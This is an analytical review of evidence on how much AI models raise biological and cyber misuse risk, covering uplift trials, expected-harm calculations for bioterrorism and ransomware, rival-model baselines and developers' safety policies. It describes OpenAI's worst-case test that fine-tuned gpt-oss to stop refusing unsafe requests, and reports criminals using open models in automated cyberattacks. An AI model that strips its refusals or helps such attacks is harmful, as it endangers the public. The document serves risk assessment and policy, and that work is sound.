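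Other measurements suggested that the AI models helped. The model group did better on four of the five tasks, and it learned to keep cells alive about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the later tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that the AI models helped.

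The cell result should also be read with caution. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group and 63% of the control group succeeded, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But the team tested four tasks this way. If the tests were independent and the models had no effect, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people who had the models came to think less of them, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

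### What the trial can rule out

*Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% on the core sequence, a difference that a trial of this size would probably have detected. Outside forecasters also expected a clear gap, with rates of 12% and 27%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the actual result and one another's forecasts.

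Because so few people finished, the trial had much less statistical power than planned. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

The result is therefore good evidence against the very large effect that people had expected, but weak evidence against a doubling. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the models cutting completion from 6.6% to under 2% or raising it to 17%. Active Site notes that with about 6% of each group succeeding, one or two lucky people can swing the result.

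After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks to estimate the effect more precisely. The models made success at a typical task of this sort an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably helped these novices a little and almost certainly didn't transform their abilities, so "AI gave no uplift in the laboratory" is a poor summary of the results.

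A larger trial would narrow the range, but ruling out small increases would take far more participants. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12% would require more than 300 people in each group, and a rise from 6.6% to 7.6% would require about 8,000. An increase of one percentage point might matter a great deal if the harm is a pandemic, and no affordable trial of novices will ever rule it out.

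If the control group's success rates in the table were independent, about 1.2% of the group would have finished all three core tasks (0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12), but 6.6% did. Success was concentrated in a few people who did well across the tasks, and one task was open only to those who had passed another. A model's effect on the average novice may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the most capable one in twenty, who are the people a security service would worry about.

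### Larger gains at the computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much more uplift with models of about the same age. The study used eight sets of tasks, none involving lab work, in which 57 novices answered hard biology questions or solved programming problems. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. On one set about practical virology problems, novices with models scored 28%, novices with only the internet scored 5%, and experts with the internet scored 22%.

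Overall, Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy rose from roughly 5% to just over 17% with models, so they were right about three and a half times as often. The novices with models were also described as "4.16× more accurate", but the confidence interval for that figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for a ratio of odds. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

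Ratios make the two trials look further apart than they are. The novices working at computers gained about 12 percentage points. In the laboratory trial, the share of people who kept their cells alive rose by 13.5 points, but the ratio was only 1.25 because 55% of the control group also succeeded. With a control group that successful, the ratio can't exceed about 1.8. A headline like "four times better" should therefore be reported with the control group's score.

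The only set of tasks where models gave no advantage is the one that best fits the critic's argument. In these tasks, every participant received the key scientific paper, and the control group scored 58% against 53% for the model group. It seems the models had mostly been helping people find and understand the right source, so their advantage disappeared once everyone had it. But this result is less reliable than the others, because part of the instructions was accidentally missing, the models sometimes refused to help, and the researchers had not given the models the paper.

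On many of the tasks, a model working alone beat the novices who were using it, so some of them would have done better to copy its answer. That suggests the trial understated what a more trusting or more experienced user could get. Only about one user in ten showed any sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

Being right about biology more often doesn't by itself enable someone to do lab work. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the two trials together suggest that models help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Working scientists also use AI a great deal but get less help from it at the bench, according to a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

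Brent and McKelvey (2025) put more weight on what models can explain. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argue from examples that models can already guide a motivated user towards a weapon. These examples matter if the user was missing exactly the step that the model explains. But they can't show that the user would have failed to work out that step without the model. Testing that requires a control group without access to the model.

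### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Two explanations for the weak laboratory result lead to different forecasts. Novices may have failed because they lacked *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people pick up by practice and find hard to put into words. Better models might not help them much with that. But if they failed because the models gave bad advice, novices will do better as the advice improves.

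Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the trial's records to find out. They work with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit whose researchers also took part in the studies by Gopal and Zhang, and did the analysis with RAND. They looked at the DNA task, the only one where the model group did worse. The task begins with choosing materials, which a person can do entirely at a computer.

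Of the 77 people in the model group, only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) completed the task. The participants' notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination of materials in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. The original analysis made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle because it counted 56 people who had requested the right materials, which implied a success rate of 21%. Many of those 56 had also requested wrong materials.

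If all 60 people who requested any materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that same rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the model group, against 18% of the control group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who followed a wrong plan may also have been less able at the bench. But it shows how modestly better advice could produce a large uplift on this task, where none was measured. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly phrased questions better.

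In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 post from SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak object to treating tacit knowledge as a single thing. They arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques take days with a teacher and weeks without one. Learning to carry out a whole procedure in the right order, or to recognise a common failure, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions, or to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented, can take years.

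They accept that the skills at the far end of this scale are a real barrier for novices, but argue that an attacker may not need them, because the simplest path to misuse requires only the basic ones. Many people have those basic skills. American universities awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and thousands of students, some still at school, enter a yearly competition in engineering living things.

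The laboratory trial partly supports this. More than half of the control group learned to keep cells alive within eight weeks and without a teacher, although the researchers had expected that task to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But only nine of 153 people completed the core sequence, and they worked in a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked. The argument depends entirely on the claim about the simplest path, which is hard to check in public because nobody responsible would publish that path. Readers have to decide how far to trust the judgment of people with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

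The argument also makes it harder to show that AI adds a lot of risk. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers already have the skills to assemble an influenza virus. If these skills are common, their absence can't be the main reason such attacks are so rare. Most people who could make the attempt presumably don't want to, or lack something else. A model that teaches bench skills would then remove a barrier that was holding back rather few people. I think Jia and colleagues do establish the narrower claim in their subtitle, that inexperience is not a security strategy.

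### Novices or trained people?

Trials mostly recruit novices, partly because novices vary less in skill than experts and so are easier to compare. A researcher with three years of experience and a professor with twenty both count as experts but will score very differently. One remedy is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with a model and one without, so that each serves as their own control.

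Numbers are the main argument for worrying about novices. Suppose one person in a million would attempt mass murder with a pathogen if they could. Among 300 million people that makes 300, while among 200,000 with a doctorate in biology it makes 0.2. A model then adds

(number who would try) × (rise in each one's chance of success)

If AI raises each novice's chance of success by 0.01 of a percentage point, the 300 novices contribute an expected 0.03 extra successes. Raising an expert's chance by 20 points adds 0.04. On these invented figures, a gain for novices too small for any trial to detect adds about as many successes as a 20-point gain for experts.

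The case for testing trained people is that some past bioattackers had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons, and members with graduate degrees led that work. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher in the US Army's own biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. It may therefore be wrong to assume that willingness to attack is equally rare in every group, and the one-in-a-million figure was only a guess.

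People who can ask a precise question and spot a wrong answer will probably benefit from a better model before beginners do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that somebody with basic university biology may gain more than a novice, and that experts may use AI to work in a neighbouring field. If so, a developer who waits for a trial to show that AI helps novices will learn about the danger late.

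If a model replaces training, beginners should gain most from it, because experts already have the knowledge it provides. If it complements training, experts should gain most. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the biologists' accuracy rose more than three times as much as the students', which suggests that models complement training, but the figures were too uncertain to settle the question. In the laboratory trial, previous experience of biology made no clear difference to how much the models helped with growing cells. But everyone in that trial was close to a beginner, so it could hardly have shown a difference.

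The strongest result for trained people comes from the *system card* of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its safety tests of the model. In one trial, 33 doctoral-level biologists designed procedures for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI models scored 0.64 out of 1, significantly higher than the 0.37 scored by those with only the internet. Even the best plan was not fully workable.

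A gain of 27 points is about twice what novices gained in either 2026 trial. We can't attribute the difference to expertise alone, because the models were also newer and the task was different. The score is for a written plan and doesn't measure the chance of success, since a plan with one fatal mistake can still earn most of the points. But the result does show that people who already know their subject can still learn from a model.

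No published trial appears to have measured how much models help trained people do laboratory work. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because trained people have the hands-on skill that novices lacked and could act on a good plan.

### Models change faster than trials

AI companies released four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial. A co-author of the trial notes this in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and proposes running large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each model in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for good written biology tests. It also took four people more than a year, and the co-author considers skilled staff scarcer than money.

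Such a schedule suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because it can tighten the safeguards if a trial finds more uplift than expected. A developer that plans to release the weights would need the result before release, since it can't tighten the safeguards afterward.

The co-author is also unsure whether trials like this one overstate or understate the real effect. Participants could not post on forums or email anyone for help, so the models may have provided help that a real attacker would get by asking a person. But participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. They worked for an hourly wage, and a determined attacker would try harder. They were also given a laboratory and supplies, so the trial couldn't measure any help with the earlier stages.

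Developers still run smaller trials of their own before a release. In November 2026 the company Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which describes a test in which novices each had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 virus, using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The test included no laboratory work. Because the group was small and one result was an outlier, the company concluded only that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

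The design can't support a conclusion that strong. Low scores in both groups would be reassuring about what a novice can do with either model in an afternoon. But participants used only their assigned model, so the study compares Beam with Kimi K3. To learn what either model adds to a search engine, the company would need a third group with only the internet, which is what 1a3orn asked for in 2023.

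## How does measured uplift become an estimate of added risk?

A trial can show that AI raises the share of novices who finish a laboratory task. The marginal risk also depends on how many people would use that skill to kill, whether they would succeed at every other step, and how many people would die if they did. No trial can measure these factors, so analysts estimate them separately and multiply the estimates.

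*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) turns measured uplift into an estimate of added risk for one kind of attack, in which a lone attacker or a group of up to five builds and releases a known virus, causing an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference. The calculation excludes states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so the total biological risk from the same AI could be higher.

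### Six numbers

The calculation multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths a year = people × share who could make the virus × share who would get past the other obstacles × share who try each year × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

The "other obstacles" include obtaining DNA, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. Righetti's summary table labels this row as the share who would be stopped, but the calculation uses the share who get through. The first four quantities differ between groups, and the last row is the product of the others. The table gives Righetti's estimates for a world without the new AI.

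| | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Of those, would get past the other obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Of those, would try each year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Attacks per 1,000 years | 5.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

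That makes about 7.7 attacks per 1,000 years, or a 0.77% chance in any one year. Righetti gives each attack about a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, because the attacker may choose a virus that doesn't spread well or health services may contain it. The yearly chance of an epidemic is therefore about 0.15%.

Righetti estimates, mostly from natural outbreaks, that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average. Multiplying the six numbers together gives roughly 3,800 expected deaths a year. Righetti's published figure is lower, at 2,000, because it is the median result of 100,000 simulations that each drew the six numbers at random from their likely ranges. Both figures are averages over very rare events, and in nearly every year nobody would die.

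### A ten-point rise

Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. In a three-month trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts scores at 7 out of 9, compared with 3.5 for teams with only the internet in an earlier study.

With the AI, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. The 90% ranges are very wide. The chance of an epidemic ranges from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Deaths range from 146 to 35,000 without the AI and from 1,200 to 305,000 with it.

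The estimate that risk rises about sevenfold is more reliable than either figure alone. If Righetti has overestimated the chance that a released virus takes off, both figures are too high by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. The overlap between their ranges therefore doesn't mean that the AI might make no difference.

Even so, most of the rise doesn't come from the quantity that a trial would measure. Righetti also assumes that the AI would double the success rate of people with doctorates and raise everyone else's from about 0.05% to 1%. Finally, he assumes that twice as many people without doctorates would try, because they would know their chances had improved. Adding these changes one at a time to the figures in the table gives:

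| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| The other groups' success rises too | 0.68% |
| The share of people without doctorates who try doubles | 1.13% |

The measured change triples the risk but accounts for only about a third of the total increase. In Righetti's simulations, the final figure is 1.05%. The help with planning has no separate row. Righetti expects lower ability elsewhere to cancel it out, since people who need AI to make a virus are probably less capable at everything else than people who could make one without it.

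Eleven reviewers, six experts and five forecasters with strong records, made their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower: the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The experts' median for deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. All eleven had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which makes the agreement less reassuring. For some inputs, two reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

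### How many people would try?

The share of people who try is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Righetti estimated it indirectly in several ways. Past cases include roughly two people with science degrees in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, which suggests 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. Known plots against US presidents suggest about 0.1 per million, if epidemic terrorism is equally rare. Multiplying the number of people with extreme beliefs by how often such people turn violent gives 0.00002 to 0.01. Experts and forecasters whom Righetti surveyed gave answers for science graduates ranging from 0.01 to 100.

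Righetti settled on 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. If the true rates for all three groups were ten times lower, the baseline chance of an epidemic would be 0.015% instead of 0.15%, and if they were ten times higher, it would be 1.5%. Uncertainty about this one input is enough to produce nearly the whole published range.

Public records may also miss most attempts. The United States has had about eight known ricin incidents this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually set out to use it. Intelligence agencies may have better figures, but outsiders can't check them.

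How much a rise in skill matters also depends on how many people try. Righetti found that if graduates' laboratory success rose to 10% and nothing else changed, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. If instead the share of graduates who try rose to one in a million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. With both changes, they exceeded 100,000. A trial that finds a large uplift is much more alarming if news of it also encourages people to try, but no trial can test whether it will.

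In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to use expected harm to set minimum thresholds that every AI company could share. They could do this roughly for cyberattacks, but judged the biological evidence too limited to support any number.

### Has a trial reached the threshold?

The eight-week laboratory trial of 2025 found no gain on its main measure, but its confidence interval doesn't quite rule out a gain of 10 points.

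The trial's figures also can't simply replace Righetti's, because the trial was shorter than the one he imagined and its participants were paid to keep coming. Righetti estimates that among people willing to spend a month on such a weapon, only about a third would persist for three months and 8% for a year. Most of the graduates who would succeed without AI are among the few who would work for at least a year. To make a large difference, AI would have to help the many who give up within six months, so a good trial would record how long people took as well as whether they finished.

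Developers' trials tend to be even further from measuring what the calculation requires. The *Beam Model Technical Report* presents its planning trial as one input to an assessment of marginal risk, but that trial can't measure the change in laboratory success.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the link between uplift and risk directly. Its 77 forecasters first gave the chance that humans would cause a large outbreak in 2028, meaning one that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3%. After they learned the result of the laboratory trial, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

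They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group succeeded. With this fivefold uplift, their median estimate for the outbreak was 0.7%, a little more than double. If half of the AI group succeeded, the median was 1.3%.

A doubling looks small beside Righetti's sevenfold increase, especially since the imagined gain is 20 points instead of 10. One reason is that the institute's question also covered accidents, such as laboratory leaks, which a better-informed novice would hardly affect. If accidents made up half of the original 0.3%, the chance of a deliberate outbreak would have risen from 0.15% to 0.55%, nearly a fourfold increase. The forecasters may also have expected fewer new people to try.

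They did not expect the trials to show such a gain soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If the control group stayed near its 2025 rate of 6.6%, the gain in 2030 would be less than half of Righetti's threshold. However, the institute notes that AI has outpaced most forecasters' short-term expectations on written benchmarks, so anyone who relies on the 11% forecast should be ready to revise it quickly.

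### Nine models of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common, so analysts have better baseline figures for them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

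One scenario is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, aimed at small and medium-sized firms. Without AI, Murray and colleagues assume 10 groups that each make 200 attacks a year. An attack succeeds 6.4% of the time and costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the yearly harm is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted use of the best AI of October 2025. The estimated risk rose in seven scenarios, most of all in phishing. It fell in two: espionage by top-level states and ransomware against large companies.

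The estimates don't show that AI makes those two attacks less dangerous. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, the ransomware attacks on smaller firms. For the others, Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts. The reason given in its answers was that AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers, which is at least possible. But its ranges also tended to be narrower than the baseline's, which can lower an average even when nobody expects the harm to fall.

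Suppose an attack usually does $10 million of damage but has a 10% chance of doing $200 million. The average damage is $29 million. An estimator who says "still about $10 million" and leaves out the 10% chance of $200 million has cut the expected harm by almost two-thirds without giving any reason why AI would reduce it.

Human and simulated experts both estimated one scenario, and the humans predicted much larger increases in risk, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups agreed closely on the chance that each step of an attack would succeed, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The estimated increases in the other scenarios may therefore be too small as well. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

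They also calculated the risk if AI could do every task in the two benchmarks they used, and found it was significantly higher still. Given how far AI has come since October 2025, this estimate is probably the better guide to the risk at the end of 2026.

The calculations omit any response by defenders to the new attacks, although defenders have AI too. Rare disasters are also hard to capture when experts give ranges around an average. If nobody makes an attack today, its baseline is zero, so any increase from AI can't be expressed as a multiple of it. The modeller has to guess the absolute number of attempts instead, as Righetti did.

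### Attackers who would have used something else

Neither set of estimates subtracts the harm that the same attackers would otherwise have done in another way. Anterola and colleagues give a formula that can account for this by adding up the marginal risk from each type of attack. If attackers switch from one method to another, the sum includes both the rise in risk from the second and the fall in risk from the first. But this works only if the list includes the methods that attackers abandon, and analysts usually list the methods that AI helps attackers use.

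The omission could be large for cybercrime. Suppose AI leads a gang to switch from stealing data to ransomware, and the gang makes 100 successful attacks a year either way. Each theft did $600,000 of damage, and each ransomware attack does $800,000. A model that counts only ransomware would show $80 million of new harm, but total damage rises by only $20 million.

Would-be bioterrorists also have simpler weapons. Righetti suggests that many people would not persist with a virus because explosives are easier. Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to make biological weapons before it turned to sarin, a nerve gas. If AI had kept the sect working on biology, it might have done less harm with sarin, and an estimate of the risk added by AI would have to subtract that reduction.

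The deduction is small when the new weapon can do far more damage than the one it replaces. On Righetti's figures, a released virus has a 20% chance of killing 2.5 million people, or 500,000 expected deaths. Suppose the attacker would otherwise plant a bomb with a 50% chance of killing 100 people, or 50 expected deaths. Trying to make the virus then causes more expected deaths if the chance that the attempt ends in a release is above 1 in 10,000.

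| Who tries | Chance of a release | Expected deaths | After subtracting the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science graduate, without the AI | 0.26% | 1,300 | 1,250 |
| Science graduate, with the AI | 2.86% | 14,300 | 14,250 |
| Person with no science degree, without the AI | 0.013% | 65 | 15 |

Subtracting the harm each person could have done with a bomb lowers the estimate of added harm by less than half a per cent for the graduate with AI, but by about three-quarters for the person with no science degree and no AI. The reduction is larger for the second person because they would almost certainly fail at the new attack and would have been nearly as dangerous with a bomb.

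The deduction removes a larger share of the expected deaths if epidemics are less severe than Righetti expects. At the low ends of his ranges, a release has a 10% chance of killing 100,000 people, or 10,000 expected deaths. The graduate with AI would then cause 286 expected deaths, and subtracting the deaths expected from the bomb would remove about 17% of them. Much of the 2.5 million average comes from the possibility of an enormous epidemic, so someone who thinks a lone attacker could never cause one should deduct a larger share.

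Added risk also depends on what else the attacker could do. From 1970 to 2019, terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people. But a 1993 US government study estimated that a large airborne anthrax attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million. Righetti thinks only a group with considerable resources could carry out such an attack. If that group switched from anthrax to a virus, most of the modelled harm might replace harm it would have done anyway. A lone attacker who wants to kill hundreds of thousands of people has no simpler weapon that could do it, so the availability of explosives is not a reason to discount the risk from that person.

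## May a developer measure its model against its rivals' models?

A lone attacker who wants to start an epidemic may have no simpler weapon, but may well have a choice of AI models. If one company's model refuses to help and a rival's complies, the attacker can use the rival's. The first company can then argue that its own safeguards make nobody safer, but it has a financial interest in this argument because it would otherwise have to pay for those safeguards. Several large AI companies have written versions of the argument into their safety policies.

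### Two baselines

Whether the argument works depends first on the baseline. A *pre-AI baseline* is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most dangerous models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers move to post-AI baselines, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

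Suppose the chance of some disaster was 1% a year before AI. Ten companies then release models one after another, and each release raises the chance by a tenth of its previous level. Every company has promised not to release a model that raises the risk by more than 25%.

| Release | Yearly chance of the disaster | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
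| First | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 1.21% | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 1.33% | 10% | 33% |
| Tenth | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |

All ten releases pass against a post-AI baseline. Against the pre-AI baseline, the third already breaks the promise.

Both calculations are correct. If the first nine models will stay available whatever the tenth company does, holding back the tenth lowers the yearly chance by only 0.24 percentage points. Measuring against a pre-AI baseline would attribute the whole 1.59-point rise to that company, which can't undo most of it. But a company that looks only at its own 0.24 points will miss that the risk has more than doubled.

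A post-AI limit also restricts the increase in risk from each release, but not the total increase over many releases. The same progress spread over twenty smaller releases would add about 4.9% each time, and so would stay within even a 5% limit. A yearly limit for all developers combined would avoid this, but no company can keep such a limit alone.

A rival's open-weight model is also a more lasting baseline than a closed one, because nobody can recall it, while the owner of a closed model can later withdraw it or improve its safeguards. A company that had relaxed its own safeguards because of a closed model would then have to notice the change and restore them.

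### The case for looking at rivals

The companies' best argument is that a safeguard has drawbacks even when it doesn't reduce the risk. Filters block some honest biologists along with the attackers, and the staff who maintain them could be doing other safety work. Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of one new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors. That system guards against models misbehaving during development, so the figure doesn't apply to misuse filters, but it shows that safeguards can use a lot of computing power.

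Suppose a filter costs £10 million a year and blocks 100 would-be attackers, 98 of whom move to a rival's model. The company is paying £5 million for each attacker it stops, and the same money might stop more attackers if spent on screening DNA orders. If only 60 move, the filter stops 40 people at £250,000 each, which could be a very good use of the money. The companies' case therefore depends on the share who switch. Studies of ordinary crime often found that offenders did not simply move elsewhere, but switching to another chatbot is much easier than switching to another kind of crime.

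Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stops to build safeguards while careless competitors carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company wrote in July 2026 that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument is reasonable, but it would also suit any company that wanted to keep selling its product, so the rules about when a company may use it matter a great deal.

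### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible before releasing it. Developers of earlier open models had often reported how frequently their models refused harmful requests, but that is of limited use when anyone can train the refusals away.

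They imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars for computing who could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could train the model up to the "High" level of danger, at which the company requires strong safeguards, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

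These questions use different baselines. The first uses a pre-AI baseline, since OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability in biology as meaningful help to a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. The second compares gpt-oss with the open-weight models of summer 2025, including DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

OpenAI answered no to both. In biology, the retrained model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's own tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The retrained model's lead over the open rivals was slight or within the margin of error on three tests, but clear on a fourth, about diagnosing faults in real laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. In cybersecurity it scored below o3, and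 none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

A flaw in the comparison strengthens the second answer. The researchers gave the extra training only to their own model, so they probably underestimated the rival models. An attacker with millions to spend on retraining gpt-oss could retrain DeepSeek's model instead.

Other gaps may instead make the comparison understate the added risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only difference between models, although some models are easier to run or retrain. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor. If a rival with the same scores needed far more hardware, gpt-oss would be the cheaper route and would make an attack possible for more people. The team also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the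 model than they did.

OpenAI asked outside reviewers, including METR, to criticise the method. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its published account. It could recommend only changes that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, but the totals in METR's table add up to eight.

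METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the results that would lead it to classify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore compare gpt-oss with its rivals but can't tell how close it came to those thresholds.

Because both answers were no, the test did not cover the hard case of a model that is dangerous by the standard of 2021 but no worse than its rivals. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this case and advise developers of open models to consider absolute risk as well, since a series of releases could reach High or even Critical levels even if no single release raises the risk much.

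The comparison was soon out of date. In August 2025 OpenAI considered the best released models well below High in cybersecurity. Thirteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, had reached Critical, the level above High, because it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra is not an open-weight model, but open models have also improved, and by autumn 2026 criminals were using some of them in automated cyberattacks.

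The baseline has changed as rivals have released new models. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2, and Reflection later compared Beam with Kimi K3. If the next developer uses Beam as its baseline, all three comparisons could find little added risk without anyone measuring how much risk the newest model adds over Kimi K2.

### What the companies' policies allow

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, ruled out measuring its models against rivals' models. The company would adjust its baseline if dangerous information became more widely available, but it would not count what other companies' language models could do. It said that doing so risked a race to the bottom. The policy allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have used it only in consultation with governments.

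The October 2024 version was much looser. According to Williams and colleagues, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, completely rewrote the earlier policy, which had committed the company to reduce its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't.

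Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, sets conditions on the use of marginal risk. If Anthropic judges the industry's total risk to be high and decides to go ahead partly because of a comparison with rivals, it must publish what it knows about those rivals, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to bring about regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic must also admit when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if it thinks its own contribution is small.

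Comparison with rivals can also make the policy stricter. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all the competitors at that level can make such a case, Anthropic must match or exceed their precautions. These commitments require strong evidence about rivals, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

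The table compares this policy with five others, drawing on Williams and colleagues and on METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Company and date of policy | Baseline for judging danger | What a rival's model can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | For novel weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | It can help justify going ahead, or require a delay or stronger precautions |
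| OpenAI, April 2025 | For help to novices in biology, the tools of 2021 | OpenAI may require weaker safeguards, on five conditions |
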